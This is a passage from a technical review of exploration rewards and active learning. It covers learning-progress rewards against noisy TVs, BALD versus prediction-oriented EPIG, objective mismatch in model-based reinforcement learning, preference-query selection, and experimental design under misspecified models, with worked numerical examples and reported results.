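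The noise in this grid is unusually easy to recognise. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which is wrong by exactly 0.5 whether the pixel is black or white. A well-trained model therefore has nearly the same total error, about 7.07, on every random pattern, and the critic's estimate came within 5% of it by step 400. With many other kinds of noise, the error would vary between observations. Because Bhaskara and Wang set negative rewards to zero, normally distributed variation with standard deviation $s$ would produce an average reward of about $0.4s$ per visit, even with a perfect estimate of the irreducible error.

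### Learning Progress Monitoring

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) also train a second network to predict errors, but they use it to estimate the model's past error instead of its eventual noise floor. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, a dynamics model $f$ predicts the next observation $o_{t+1}$ from the current observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$. An error model $g$ predicts how large $f$'s error would have been before $f$'s latest update.

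Let $\tau$ count the updates, and let $d$ be the number of values in an observation. The current error and the reward are

$$\varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}=\log\!\Big(\frac1d\big\|o_{t+1}-f^{(\tau)}(o_t,a_t)\big\|^2\Big),\qquad r_t=g^{(\tau)}(o_t,a_t)-\varepsilon_t^{(\tau)} .$$

The agent stores recent errors in a fixed-size queue. At each update, the error model trains on errors that the previous version of the dynamics model made, while the dynamics model trains on the stored observations. The agent gets no exploration reward until the queue is full. After that, the reward is positive when the current error is lower than the old model's expected error, and negative when it is higher. On pure noise, the two errors are equal on average, so the average reward should be zero once the error model is accurate.

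Hou and colleagues first checked this with images of handwritten digits. A particular image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, while an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Their reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA, the method from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error. Its reward took about 400 steps to reach zero, and for part of that time it was higher for the random transition than for the predictable one.

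Hou and colleagues next tested agents in a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable positions. They ran it without noise, with a wall of flickering pixels, and with an idle action that replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,348 positions on average over the three versions, 7.6% more than agents using the next-best method. They visited the most positions in both noisy versions, but without noise, agents rewarded for observations unlike earlier ones visited slightly more.

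A test with a simulated car in a valley shows a clearer trade-off. In the noisy version, the agent can freeze the car and receive random observations instead. The table shows what percentage of 100 position-and-speed regions the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Method | What the agent earns reward for | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Fall in expected log error | 76.5 | 67.0 |
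| Ensemble | Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| EDT | Distance in time from earlier observations | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME | Difference between successive states, scaled by model disagreement | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| RND | Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| AMA | Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| IDF | Prediction error in learned features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

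Four methods explored more than Learning Progress Monitoring when there was no noise. With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest average, but it led the ensemble by only 6 points, and its results had a standard deviation of 14.6. The evidence that noise reduces its exploration less than it reduces other methods' is stronger than the evidence that it explores best.

Learning Progress Monitoring also had the highest score in four of six Atari tests. Adding noise cut its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *UpNDown*, and left it almost unchanged in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The strongest method in the ordinary version of *Space Invaders* lost its entire score when Hou and colleagues added noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, Learning Progress Monitoring made meaningful progress within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least twice as many. The maze,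 car and game tests measured coverage or points, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate the learned models were.

### What the guarantee assumes

Hou and colleagues also prove a link between their reward and information gain. They assume independent Gaussian noise and a likelihood that depends on the model's parameters $\theta$ only through the mean squared error:

$$\log p(D\mid\theta)=-c\log\mathrm{MSE}(\theta)+\text{constant},\qquad c>0 .$$

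Here $D$ is the data, and $\theta_D$ is a setting of the parameters that fits the data well, such as the best-fitting one. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}[\log\mathrm{MSE}(\theta)]-\log\mathrm{MSE}(\theta_D)\ \ge\ \frac{\text{information gain}}{c}.$$

The left side is the theoretical form of the reward. It is zero whenever the information gain is zero, and if different parameters produce different errors, it is zero in no other case.

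The inequality does not show that more reward means more information, although Hou and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain. For example, if $c=1$ and the prior is split equally between a model with mean squared error 1 and another with error 6, the reward is 0.90 and the information gain is 0.28, in natural-log units. If the prior instead gives the model with error 1 a probability of 0.9 and a model with error 22,000 a probability of 0.1, the reward rises to 1.00 while the information gain falls to 0.11. The theorem limits how far the reward can fall below the scaled information gain, but it sets no upper limit, so it does not rule out excessive reward for an agent that chases noise.

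The implemented system also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem averages the old error over all parameter settings that the prior allows, while the system averages the errors of a single dynamics model over recent transitions. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is hard to extend beyond independent Gaussian noise, and they rely on the experiments for other cases.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on the ratio of the errors before and after training. If training halves the squared error of a noiseless prediction from 0.0001 to 0.00005, the reward is $\log 2=0.69$. Now suppose another prediction has a noise variance of 1, and training halves the reducible part of its squared error from 0.1 to 0.05. If observations have many pixels, so that their average error barely fluctuates, the reward is about $\log(1.10/1.05)=0.05$. The second improvement reduces squared error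 by 1,000 times as much, but the reward for the first is about 15 times as large.

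## What if the agent learns about the wrong part of the problem?

An agent can learn a lot without answering the designer's question. Suppose the designer wants to know the value at a target location, which has variance 1, but the agent cannot measure there. It can measure at a far location or a near one, each with noise variance 0.1. The far location has variance 4 and zero covariance with the target. The near location has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with the target. A reading at a location with variance $v$ gives $\tfrac12\ln(1+v/0.1)$ nats (natural-log units) of information about the value there.

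| Reading | Information about the measured location, in nats | Target variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 1.86 | 1 |
| Near | 1.20 | $1-0.9^2/1.1\approx0.26$ |

An agent rewarded for total information gain would choose the far location, where it would learn something irrelevant to the target. The problems in the earlier sections don't explain this choice, because the model is correct, the noise is small and the reward telescopes.

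With only one far location, the waste is small. A second reading there would give 0.34 nats, so the agent would move on to the near location. But if there were 100 far locations, all unrelated to one another and to the target, the agent would measure all of them before the near one. After 50 readings it would have gained about 93 nats, and the target's variance would still be 1.

### Information about parameters or predictions

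The best-known score for total information is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It measures the expected information gain about the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(\theta)]-H[p(\theta\mid x,y)]\big]=H[p(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $p(\theta)$ is the model's current distribution over its parameters, and $y$ is the label or reading the agent would get at $x$. The right-hand form is large when the model's overall prediction of $y$ is uncertain but each setting of the parameters gives a confident prediction. The settings then disagree, which explains the name. For a Gaussian process, $\theta$ is the entire unknown function, so the BALD scores in the example are 1.86 for the far location and 1.20 for the near one.

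Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose measuring information about predictions instead. Their score, the expected predictive information gain or EPIG, requires a target distribution $p_*(x_*)$, which describes the inputs on which people will use the model. If $y_*$ is the unknown label of a random target input $x_*$, then

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x_*\sim p_*}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(y_*\mid x_*)]-H[p(y_*\mid x_*,x,y)]\big].$$

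When the predictions are Gaussian, the information about a single target is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{VV_*}{VV_*-C^2},$$

where $V$ and $V_*$ are the predicted variances of readings at $x$ and $x_*$, including noise, and $C$ is their covariance. In the example, the near location has $V=V_*=1.1$ and $C=0.9$, which gives 0.55 nats. The far location has $C=0$ and gives none, so EPIG ranks the two locations correctly.

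*Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth, 2024) proves that EPIG can never exceed BALD. A label provides information about $y_*$ only through what it reveals about $\theta$, and some of what it reveals about $\theta$ may not affect $y_*$.

An agent can gain unlimited information about a function while learning almost nothing about the part that matters. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2023) consider a Gaussian process with kernel $\exp(-(x-x')^2)$ and noise variance 1, where predictions matter only between 0 and 1. The agent takes $M$ readings at $M, 2M,\dots,M^2$. With $M=10$, the readings give about 3.5 nats of information about the function but lower the variance in the target interval by less than $10^{-70}$. As $M$ grows, the information about the function goes to infinity while the information about any target goes to zero.

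Choosing the input with the highest EPIG also minimises the log loss expected under the model on the target inputs after the next label. Integrated variance reduction does the same for squared error. In their work on loss-driven scores, Huang and colleagues derive both from one formula by changing the loss. They obtain BALD by keeping log loss and making the parameters the quantity of interest.

By the same principle, an agent could earn a reward after each observation equal to the fall in the average entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of target inputs. These rewards add up to the total fall in that entropy over the run. The reward in *VIME* measures information about a network's weights, so, like BALD, it can favour observations that do little to improve those predictions.

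### Comparing BALD and EPIG

Bickford Smith and colleagues first compared the scores on a problem with two-dimensional inputs and two classes. In each of 100 runs, the program chose inputs from a pool until it had 50 labels. With 100,000 inputs in the pool, BALD led to much lower accuracy than random choice, while EPIG did well. BALD kept selecting inputs at the edges of the space, where the model was uncertain but test inputs were rare. Larger pools made its results worse because they contained more of these unusual inputs, even though the pool came from the same distribution as the test data.

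The next tests used three public datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings. With 300 labels and two kinds of model, EPIG clearly beat BALD in some cases and matched it in the others. The final tests used three versions of a set of handwritten digit images.

| Version | Digits in the pool | Digits the model must classify |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | All ten, equally common | All ten, equally common |
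| Unbalanced | 5 to 9 each ten times as common as each of 0 to 4 | All ten, equally common |
| Redundant | All ten, equally common | Only 1 and 7 |

EPIG beat BALD and random choice in every version. Its lead over BALD was by far the largest in the redundant version, where random choice would use about 240 of 300 labels on digits other than 1 and 7.

In a follow-up, Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth used networks that had already learned from unlabelled images, so only a small final part needed labels. BALD sometimes did worse than random choice, while EPIG was reliably better. This confirms the earlier result with a different kind of model, although all three also worked on the original paper. They warn that both scores assume exact Bayesian updates.

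Frey (2026), in *When, Where, How*, ran an independent test and got a more qualified result. The test used tabular foundation models, which are networks trained on many synthetic tables that can predict from a new table's labelled rows without further training. To compute EPIG, Frey adds a candidate row once with each possible label and records how the predictions for the target rows change. Frey compared ten ways of choosing up to 100 labels on twenty datasets, with ten runs for each.

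Frey's version of EPIG beat the best earlier rule on 15 of the 20 datasets. But for the first few dozen labels, spreading the choices across the input space worked best, probably because the model's predictions were still too poor to guide the choice. A much simpler rule finds the targets the model is least certain about and labels the available rows most similar to them. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from EPIG's, with about an eighth of the computation. Even rules that used the target inputs without any measure of uncertainty beat random choice. Knowing where the targets are may therefore matter more than calculating the information exactly.

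EPIG can also undervalue readings that would improve the model's assumptions. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG ignores what the model would learn from new data about its hyperparameters, such as the setting that controls how quickly a kernel's values fall with distance. In the opening example, the covariance of 0.9 comes from the kernel. If the kernel is wrong, the near reading may be less useful than it seems, and the agent might need readings elsewhere to discover this.

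Labels in a data stream may arrive with the inputs, so a program could use both to decide which examples to keep. *Prediction-Oriented Subsampling from Data Streams* (2025) compares ordinary EPIG with a variant that does this, and ordinary EPIG consistently performs better. Selecting by label distorts the data. For example, if a program kept only the heads from a series of fair coin tosses, the model would learn that the coin always lands heads.

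### Choosing the target distribution

With EPIG, the designer has to choose the target distribution. The simplest option is to draw targets from the pool of unlabelled inputs. This worked well in all three digit tests, even the redundant one, where 80% of the pool showed irrelevant digits. That test may have been an easy case, because the model had to label the other digits "neither" during training, so learning to recognise them also helped it separate the 1s and 7s from the rest.

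Pools often reflect what was easy to collect, so it is safer to sample target inputs separately from the intended use. These inputs need no labels, which helps when privacy rules or cost make labelling hard. If the designer knows only how common each class will be in use, Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest reweighting the pool with the model's class predictions, so that inputs that seem to belong to under-represented classes count for more. The weights may be poor while the model is still inaccurate.

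An input can be unlike anything in the target distribution and still share a feature with the targets that makes its label informative. In the opening example, the near location is the one worth measuring, even though it is not a target. Discarding seemingly irrelevant inputs from the pool and using BALD on the rest might seem simpler, but it could remove inputs like this one.

How often an input occurs may also not reflect how much it matters. Suppose 95% of a factory's samples are intact and 5% are cracked. One measurement would cut the variance by 0.1 for intact samples, and another would cut it by 1 for cracked ones. Weighted by frequency, the reductions are 0.095 and 0.05, so the agent should learn about intact samples. If an error on a cracked sample matters ten times as much, the second figure becomes 0.5 and the agent should learn about cracked samples instead.

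The choice of what to predict also matters. Suppose a patient's outcome is $b$ without a treatment and $b+\tau$ with it. Learning $b$ makes both outcomes easier to predict but does not reveal the treatment's effect, $\tau$. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) develops prediction-oriented active learning for estimating such effects.

In reinforcement learning, the agent should not control which states are used to calculate its reward. If the reward is the drop in average uncertainty over recently visited states, the agent can earn it without any learning by moving to places where the model is already certain. Measuring uncertainty over a fixed set of states prevents this.

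### Learning a model for control

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of how its actions change the environment and uses the model to plan. Designers usually train the model to predict accurately, but they judge the agent by how well it performs the task. Researchers call this difference objective mismatch.

Suppose a robot's best route crosses 5 of 100 regions. One model has an error of 0.1 in every region. Another has an error of 0.01 in the five regions on the route and 1 in the other 95, so its average error is about 0.95. The second model is much worse on average but could be better for following the route. Its errors elsewhere still matter if they make a bad shortcut look good, so the agent has to learn enough about the alternatives to reject them.

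Mehta, Paria and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, score observations by their information about the optimal trajectory $\tau^*$, the sequence of states that the best policy would visit. For an action $a$ in state $s$, followed by an unknown next state $s'$, the score is

$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\tau^*}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[H(\tau^*\mid D)-H(\tau^*\mid D\cup\{(s,a,s')\})\big],$$

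where $D$ is the data so far. They target the trajectory because a full policy also specifies what to do in states that the agent will never reach.

To estimate the score, the program draws several possible versions of the environment from a Gaussian process and plans the best trajectory in each. It then calculates how much knowing each trajectory would reduce the uncertainty about $s'$. A shortcut that might be optimal appears in some of these trajectories, so the agent has a reason to investigate it. An area that no plausible plan would enter gets a low score, even if the model is very uncertain about it.

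Mehta and colleagues compared choosing transitions by this score with choosing the most uncertain transitions and with gathering data by attempting the task. All three methods used Gaussian processes. The table shows the median number of observations, over five runs, that each method needed to match a planner that knows the true dynamics.

| Task | Information about the optimal trajectory | Uncertainty about the dynamics | Attempting the task |
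|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a narrow path between lava pools | 11 | 41 | 41 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 16 | 46 | 46 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 91 | 121 | 161 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 251 | Not solved | 751 |
| Controlling plasma pressure | 96 | Not solved | 36 |

The trajectory score needed the fewest observations on four tasks. On the plasma task, attempting the task needed fewer observations than the trajectory score, perhaps because the agent then collects data in the states that its planner uses. The two methods that score transitions can observe any state, which is practical in a simulator but rarely on a physical machine. The trajectory score takes a lot of computation because it requires running the planner in every sampled version of the environment.

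One run with the robot arm shows objective mismatch. One model was trained on data chosen for the trajectory, and the other on the most uncertain transitions. The first made much larger errors at random points but was much more accurate on the transitions that the planner used. Only the first model solved the task, so a designer who checked only the average error would have chosen the wrong one.

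The two goals in the microscope study, finding the strongest response and lowering average error, differ in the same way. This distinction is a reason to reward better decisions directly.

### Asking about preferences

An agent can also gather irrelevant information when it is learning what a person wants. In preference-based reward learning, a person sees two behaviours and says which is better. The program uses the answers to update a probability distribution over the parameters $w$ of a reward function $R_w$. The standard method is to choose the question whose answer is expected to provide the most information about $w$.

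Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that this wastes questions, because different parameters can lead to the same behaviour. A parameter may also affect only a few rare behaviours, yet the standard method treats uncertainty about it as seriously as any other. They instead choose the question $Q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid Q,q}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big],$$

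where $q$ is the person's answer and $f$ measures how similar two reward functions are in practice, for example in how they rank a set of behaviours. The inner average compares pairs of reward functions that remain plausible after the answer. If all of them would rank the behaviours in the same way, there is no need to find out which one is right.

Three experiments tested the method in settings where the program asks questions in one domain and uses the learned reward in another. The first used artificial data with 15 features. The second used a simulated robot that feeds a patient, where the program asked questions about one model of arm and used the reward on a different model. In the third, the program learned about writing quality from posts in a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. In all three, the new method's learned rewards matched the true rewards in the second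 domain better than the standard method's did.

Choosing questions using a given measure of similarity usually gave the best results on that measure. In the writing test, however, questions chosen to predict people's answers also gave the best match on a measure of rankings. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the questions were chosen by planning only one question ahead.

The new method also has an advantage in this comparison because its similarity measure uses examples from the second domain, while the standard method has no information about that domain. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this extra information about where the reward will be used, as in Frey's results. The answers also came from a simulated person who agreed with the true reward about 95% of the time, so the tests do not show how well the method handles the less regular mistakes that real people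 make.

### When future tasks are unknown

A target distribution is only useful if the designer can predict how people will use the model. Suppose that in the opening example, someone will later need the value at the far location with probability $q$, and the value at the original target otherwise. A far reading would cut the far location's variance from 4 to about 0.10, while a near reading would cut the target's variance from 1 to 0.26. The expected reductions are $3.90q$ and $0.74(1-q)$, so the far reading is better whenever $q$ is above about 16%.

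*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also gives a theoretical reason to value information about parameters. It shows that BALD can be interpreted as an estimate of how much an observation will improve predictions over an endless series of future observations. Information that looks irrelevant to the next few predictions may matter for later ones. However, in the paper's experiments, BALD was often a poor estimate of this long-run improvement. Predictive entropy was usually more accurate, but BALD still chose better training data, so its success probably has another explanation as well.

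*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must explore before they know their task, then act well without further training once they receive a reward function. The method describes each task by a vector $z$. A network estimates another vector, $F(s,a,z)$, which summarises where the agent is likely to go after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The product $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$ gives the action's value, which is the total discounted reward expected to follow it.

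Five networks estimate $F$, and their disagreement measures uncertainty. The agent follows the policy whose value is most uncertain. Uncertainty about a policy's value can differ from uncertainty about $F$. Suppose two networks estimate $F$ as $(2,1)$ and $(2,5)$. For a task with $z=(1,0)$, both give a value of 2, so their disagreement about $F$ doesn't affect the value. For $z=(0,1)$, the values are 1 and 5.

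In a simulated maze, uncertainty about $F$ explained only 18% of the variation in uncertainty about value. Yet when Armengol Urpí and colleagues used each to guide exploration, the agents performed about equally well on later tasks, possibly because they were preparing for many tasks and almost any part of $F$ could matter for one of them. Agents guided by value uncertainty also learned from less data than agents that followed randomly chosen policies, although the advantage was smaller in an easier environment.

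General exploration wastes many readings when only a small part of the environment turns out to matter. Suppose there are 100 unrelated locations, each with variance 1, and the agent can take 20 readings with noise variance 0.1. If it measures 20 random locations once each and the task later involves ten of the 100, it will have measured two of those ten on average, leaving an average variance of about 0.82 over the ten. If it had known the task, it could have measured each of the ten twice and reduced the average to 0.05. An agent that can gather more data after learning its task should therefore save some of its readings until then.

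Designers can often narrow the range of tasks without knowing which one will come up. The full state of a simulated four-legged robot takes 78 numbers to describe, but Armengol Urpí and colleagues assume that rewards will depend only on how the body is moving and whether it is upright. They train the part of the model that represents rewards on those features alone. This prepares the agent for standing, walking, running and jumping, but the model may be of little use for a task that depends on where the robot puts its feet.

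## What if the model's uncertainty is itself wrong?

Even with the right targets, an agent can choose badly if the model's uncertainty about them is wrong. Suppose the true curve is $f(x)=x^2$ on $[0,1]$, but the model is a straight line through the origin, $y=wx$. No slope $w$ gives the true curve, so the model is misspecified. The designer wants a low mean squared error over the whole interval.

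If the prior on $w$ is very broad, the variance of the slope after $n$ readings with noise variance $\nu$ is $\nu/\sum_i x_i^2$. A reading at $x=1$ adds 1 to the sum, while readings spread evenly over the interval add 1/3 each on average.

| Where the agent measures | Variance of the slope | Slope after many readings | Mean squared error after many readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at $x=1$ | $\nu/n$ | 1 | 0.033 |
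| Evenly from 0 to 1 | $3\nu/n$ | 0.75 | 0.0125 |

Measuring only at $x=1$ gives a third of the variance but more than twice the error. Rewarding lower predictive variance instead would not help, because the line's predictive variance at $x$ is $x^2$ times the variance of the slope.

With few readings, the agent's choice to measure only at $x=1$ is still good. The expected error, including noise, is $0.033+\nu/(3n)$ for $n$ readings at $x=1$ and $0.0125+\nu/n$ for $n$ readings spread evenly. If $\nu=1$, measuring only at $x=1$ is better for fewer than 32 readings and worse for more. Misspecification therefore matters most when the agent takes many readings, because noise no longer dominates the error.

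The problem also can't be seen in the readings at $x=1$, since a line with slope 1 fits them perfectly. Evenly spread readings would show a curve that starts below the fitted line and ends above it.

A more flexible model would give the agent a reason to measure elsewhere. Take $y=wx+ux^2$, with independent priors of variance 1 on $w$ and $u$. Readings at $x=1$ reveal only the sum $w+u$, so no number of them can bring the average predictive variance over the interval below about 0.017. To earn more reward, the agent has to take readings at other values of $x$.

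### A variance that ignores the readings

With a fixed kernel and noise level, a Gaussian process's variance doesn't depend on the observed values, so even an absurd reading reduces the model's uncertainty. If the prior mean is 0 and the prior variance and noise variance are both 1, a reading of 50 cuts the variance to 0.5, even though the reading is about 35 standard deviations from the prediction.

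The reason is that the designer specifies in advance how informative each reading is. For a single location,

$$\frac{1}{v_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{v_t}+\frac{1}{\nu},$$

so the reading moves the mean, but only the assumed noise affects the variance. The kernel similarly fixes how much a reading at one location reveals about another. The fall in variance is what the agent would learn if these assumptions were right, and no reading can count against them.

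Re-estimating the kernel's settings from the data lets a surprising reading raise the variance. But the program can choose only among kernels the designer allowed. It also usually treats the best-fitting settings as known exactly, which can make the variance too small when data are scarce.

Some calibration errors barely affect the agent's choices. If every variance is four times too small, the same location still has the highest variance, and multiplying all the variances by four restores calibration. It is more serious if the variances are in the wrong order, and good average calibration can hide this problem. Suppose the expected squared error is 1 at half of the locations and 9 at the other half, while the model's variance is 5 everywhere. The average is exactly right, but the variance doesn't help the agent choose where to measure.

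### Approximate uncertainty

Even if a model can represent the truth, its uncertainty may be only approximate. Designers can use several substitutes for exact updates, such as the three estimators in Kalinin's microscope study, and each can fail in a different way.

A random forest averages many decision trees, and their disagreement serves as its uncertainty estimate. Each tree predicts a constant value beyond its last split. If the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, the trees therefore disagree no more at $x=5$ than at $x=1$, although the forest has no data near 5.

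An ensemble of neural networks also measures uncertainty by disagreement, which is small whenever the networks make the same mistake. If an ensemble of lines through the origin learns from many readings at $x=1$, every line will have a slope close to 1 and predict about 0.5 at $x=0.5$, where the true value is 0.25.

Designers can also keep dropout running after training and treat the variation in the predictions as uncertainty. This variation doesn't necessarily shrink as the model gets more data. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight of 1, and dropout sets the weight to zero 10% of the time. At $x=1$ the predictions have a variance of 0.09, whether the model learned the weight from ten readings or ten thousand.

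With a learned kernel, a neural network converts each input into features, and a Gaussian process compares those features. If the network gives two different inputs the same features, the model treats them as one location. With prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1, a reading at either input cuts the variance at both to 0.09, even if their true values are unrelated.

### Data that the agent chose

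The agent's choices can also bias the data. Suppose the readings at a location are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the first reading is negative, the agent records it and moves on. If it is positive, the agent takes a second reading and records the average of the two. The second reading tends to pull a high value back towards zero, but a low value gets no second reading, so the recorded value averages about −0.20. An agent that returns to promising locations can produce this bias even when the instrument works correctly.

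A correct model with exact Bayesian updates has no such bias when averaged over its prior, but with a misspecified model the agent's choice of locations affects the fit. In the opening example, if half of the readings are at $x=1$ and the rest are spread evenly, the slope settles at about 0.94 and the mean squared error at 0.024.

Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs in the training data and those in use. A common correction weights each reading by how often its input occurs in use, divided by how often it occurs in the data. In the mixed example, this would bring the slope back to 0.75, but only by discounting almost all the extra readings at $x=1$. If the agent had measured only at $x=1$, no weights could repair the data. A calibration check on the agent's own readings would not reveal the problem, because the line is right at $x=1$.

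### Choosing experiments with a wrong model

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse how the choice of data affects a misspecified model. Let $\hat f$ be the fitted model and $\bar f$ the best approximation to $f$ that the model can represent. The mean squared error over the inputs in use is then

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f-f)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(\bar f-f)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(\hat f-\bar f)^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f-f)(\hat f-\bar f)].$$

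The first term on the right is the error of the best fit, which no choice of data can reduce. The second term is the distance between the fitted model and the best fit. The third is positive if these two errors tend to point in the same direction and negative if they tend to cancel. For the line with slope 1, the three terms are 0.0125, 0.0208 and 0, which add up to 0.033.

R-IDeA multiplies information gain by two other factors. One favours inputs that make the training data more like the inputs the model is used on. The other favours inputs where the current model disagrees with a second model, trained to fit the same data while differing from the first. The aim is to find inputs where a new reading would correct the fitted model's error in a direction that also offsets the misspecification.

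In one test, Tang and colleagues fitted a line to $1+2x-0.5x^2$ between −4 and 4, with ten readings in each of 20 runs. Readings at the two ends of the interval are the most informative for fitting a line, but splitting them equally between the ends would give a mean squared error of about 34, compared with 5.7 for the best possible line. In the experiment, standard information gain did worse than random choice, and R-IDeA did best. When the model was quadratic, and therefore correct, all the methods ended with similar errors.

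R-IDeA also had the lowest error in tests on locating signal sources and on drug concentrations, even though the inputs it chose were less like those in use than the other methods' inputs were, so representative data are not the whole explanation. But offsetting errors cannot explain the result with the line, because the last term in the formula is always zero there. R-IDeA must therefore have brought the fitted line closer to the best one.

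Tang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error, but it is too loose to guarantee much in small experiments. With ten readings, values between −1 and 1, and 1,000 candidate functions, the limit is at least 35 at 95% confidence, even though the squared error can't exceed 4. They acknowledge that the tightness of the limit needs study. R-IDeA's settings also need to be chosen carefully, because with a low weight on representative data it did worse than random choice when the misspecification was severe.

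Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, change the update as well as the choice of experiment. They replace Bayes' rule with

$$p(\theta\mid x,y)\propto p(\theta)\,e^{-\omega\,\ell_\theta(x,y)},$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is a loss that measures how badly the parameters $\theta$ fit the reading, and $\omega$ controls how quickly the model learns. Using surprisal as the loss, with $\omega=1$, gives Bayes' rule again. Their preferred loss gives less weight to readings far from the prediction. The acquisition score is then the expected change in beliefs under this cautious update, and the same loss gives suspicious outcomes less influence on the score.

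One of their tests involved choosing when to take five blood samples to learn how a drug moves through the body. In the version with outliers, each reading had a 50% chance of being 1 to 4 units too low. The table shows two measures of the final predictions, averaged over 100 runs. Lower is better for both. The discrepancy compares the whole distribution of predictions with the true one. The error is the root-mean-square difference between random draws from the two distributions, so it penalises wide predictions as well as wrong ones.

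| Choice of times and update | Discrepancy, correct model | Discrepancy, outliers | Error, correct model | Error, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, Bayes' rule | 0.11 | 0.52 | 1.40 | 1.92 |
| Robust score, robust update | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 3.03 |
| Information gain, robust update | 0.37 | 0.40 | 3.03 | 3.28 |
| Random times, robust update | 0.43 | 0.42 | 3.28 | 3.33 |

With outliers, the robust method had a lower discrepancy than the standard method, but when the model was correct, its discrepancy was about three times as high as the standard method's. Most of the improvement with outliers came from the robust update, which reduced the discrepancy from 0.52 to 0.40 even with the standard choice of times. The standard method had lower error in both cases. Barlas and colleagues give more weight to the discrepancy because it reflects the whole distribution, but a designer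 who wants low error might reasonably choose the standard method.

Protection against one kind of misspecification may not help with another. R-IDeA did well when the model had the wrong shape, but its discrepancy of 1.35 in the outlier test was the worst of all the methods. The robust update is designed for outliers and incorrect noise, and it would not help the agent that measures only at $x=1$, because every reading there fits the line.

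A robust method can also fail because it relies on the model's uncertainty. An earlier rule from Laplante and colleagues uses the predictive variance to decide which readings look like outliers. Barlas and colleagues tried it on a regression problem where the true parameters were far from the prior. The variance fell before the predictions became accurate, so the rule discounted good readings. Its error was 6.95, compared with 1.74 for the standard method. A schedule that starts by treating most readings as reliable and gradually becomes stricter reduced the error to 1.60.

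*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the problem as a game in which the experimenter chooses a design and an imagined opponent then chooses the true process that makes it least informative. That process must lie within a fixed distance of the assumed model, called the misspecification budget. Without this limit, the opponent could always make the readings independent of the unknown quantity, so every design would be worthless in the worst case. The experimenter has to set the budget, which requires some idea of how wrong the model might be.

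### An early test with language models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether approximate uncertainty estimates could reduce the human labelling needed. A reward model predicts which of two texts a person would prefer, and its scores can guide the training of a language model. Christiano and colleagues had earlier used ensembles to choose which comparisons people would label for simulated robots and Atari games, which reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks.

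Gleave and Irving applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. Each member of their ensemble started as the same pretrained language model with a new, random final layer. They then trained each whole network on a different random sample of the comparisons. The program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the most informative one by its score, until it had 4,096 labels.

None of the three active methods did significantly better over five runs than choosing comparisons at random. One chose the comparisons whose outcome was least certain, another chose those on which the ensemble disagreed most, and the third followed the preferences of a randomly selected ensemble member.

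To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could measure each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error rose from 0.25 with three members to only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. The probabilities were still well calibrated overall. When the model gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time, but the researchers could not tell from this which predictions more data would improve.

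Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained network. They conclude that poor uncertainty estimates largely explain why active learning failed, which is plausible but not certain. If uncertainty and error were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.36, the most uncertain of 16 examples would have an expected error about 0.64 standard deviations above average. Active learning could therefore still have had some advantage over random choice, unless the examples with large errors taught the model little. Gleave and Irving also note that random choice may be unusually hard to beat on this task.

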